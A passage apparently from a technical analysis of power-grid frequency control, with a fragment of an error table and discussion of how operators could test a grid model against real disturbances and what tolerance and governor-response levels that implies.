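| 50% | 0.171 | 0.157 | 8.7% |
| 46% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 10.0% |

By 50 percent, model B is wrong by about three times the typical reading error, so the operators would have good evidence against it after a trip too small to trigger any relay. If they wanted three trips at each of five steps, and 10 to 15 usable disturbances happened a year, the process would take 12 to 18 months.

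They would also have to choose the tolerance carefully. AEMO's 10 percent is reasonable for commissioning a plant, but model B would stay just within it until only 46 percent of the governor response was in service. At that level, it predicts a drop of 0.499 Hz after the large loss, barely under the 0.5 Hz limit. If operators accept errors of up to 10 percent, the controller has to keep its predicted drop below 0.45 Hz. With model B, that means keeping 53 percent of the governor response in service, and frequency on the real grid would then settle at 59.51 Hz, just above the relays' threshold.
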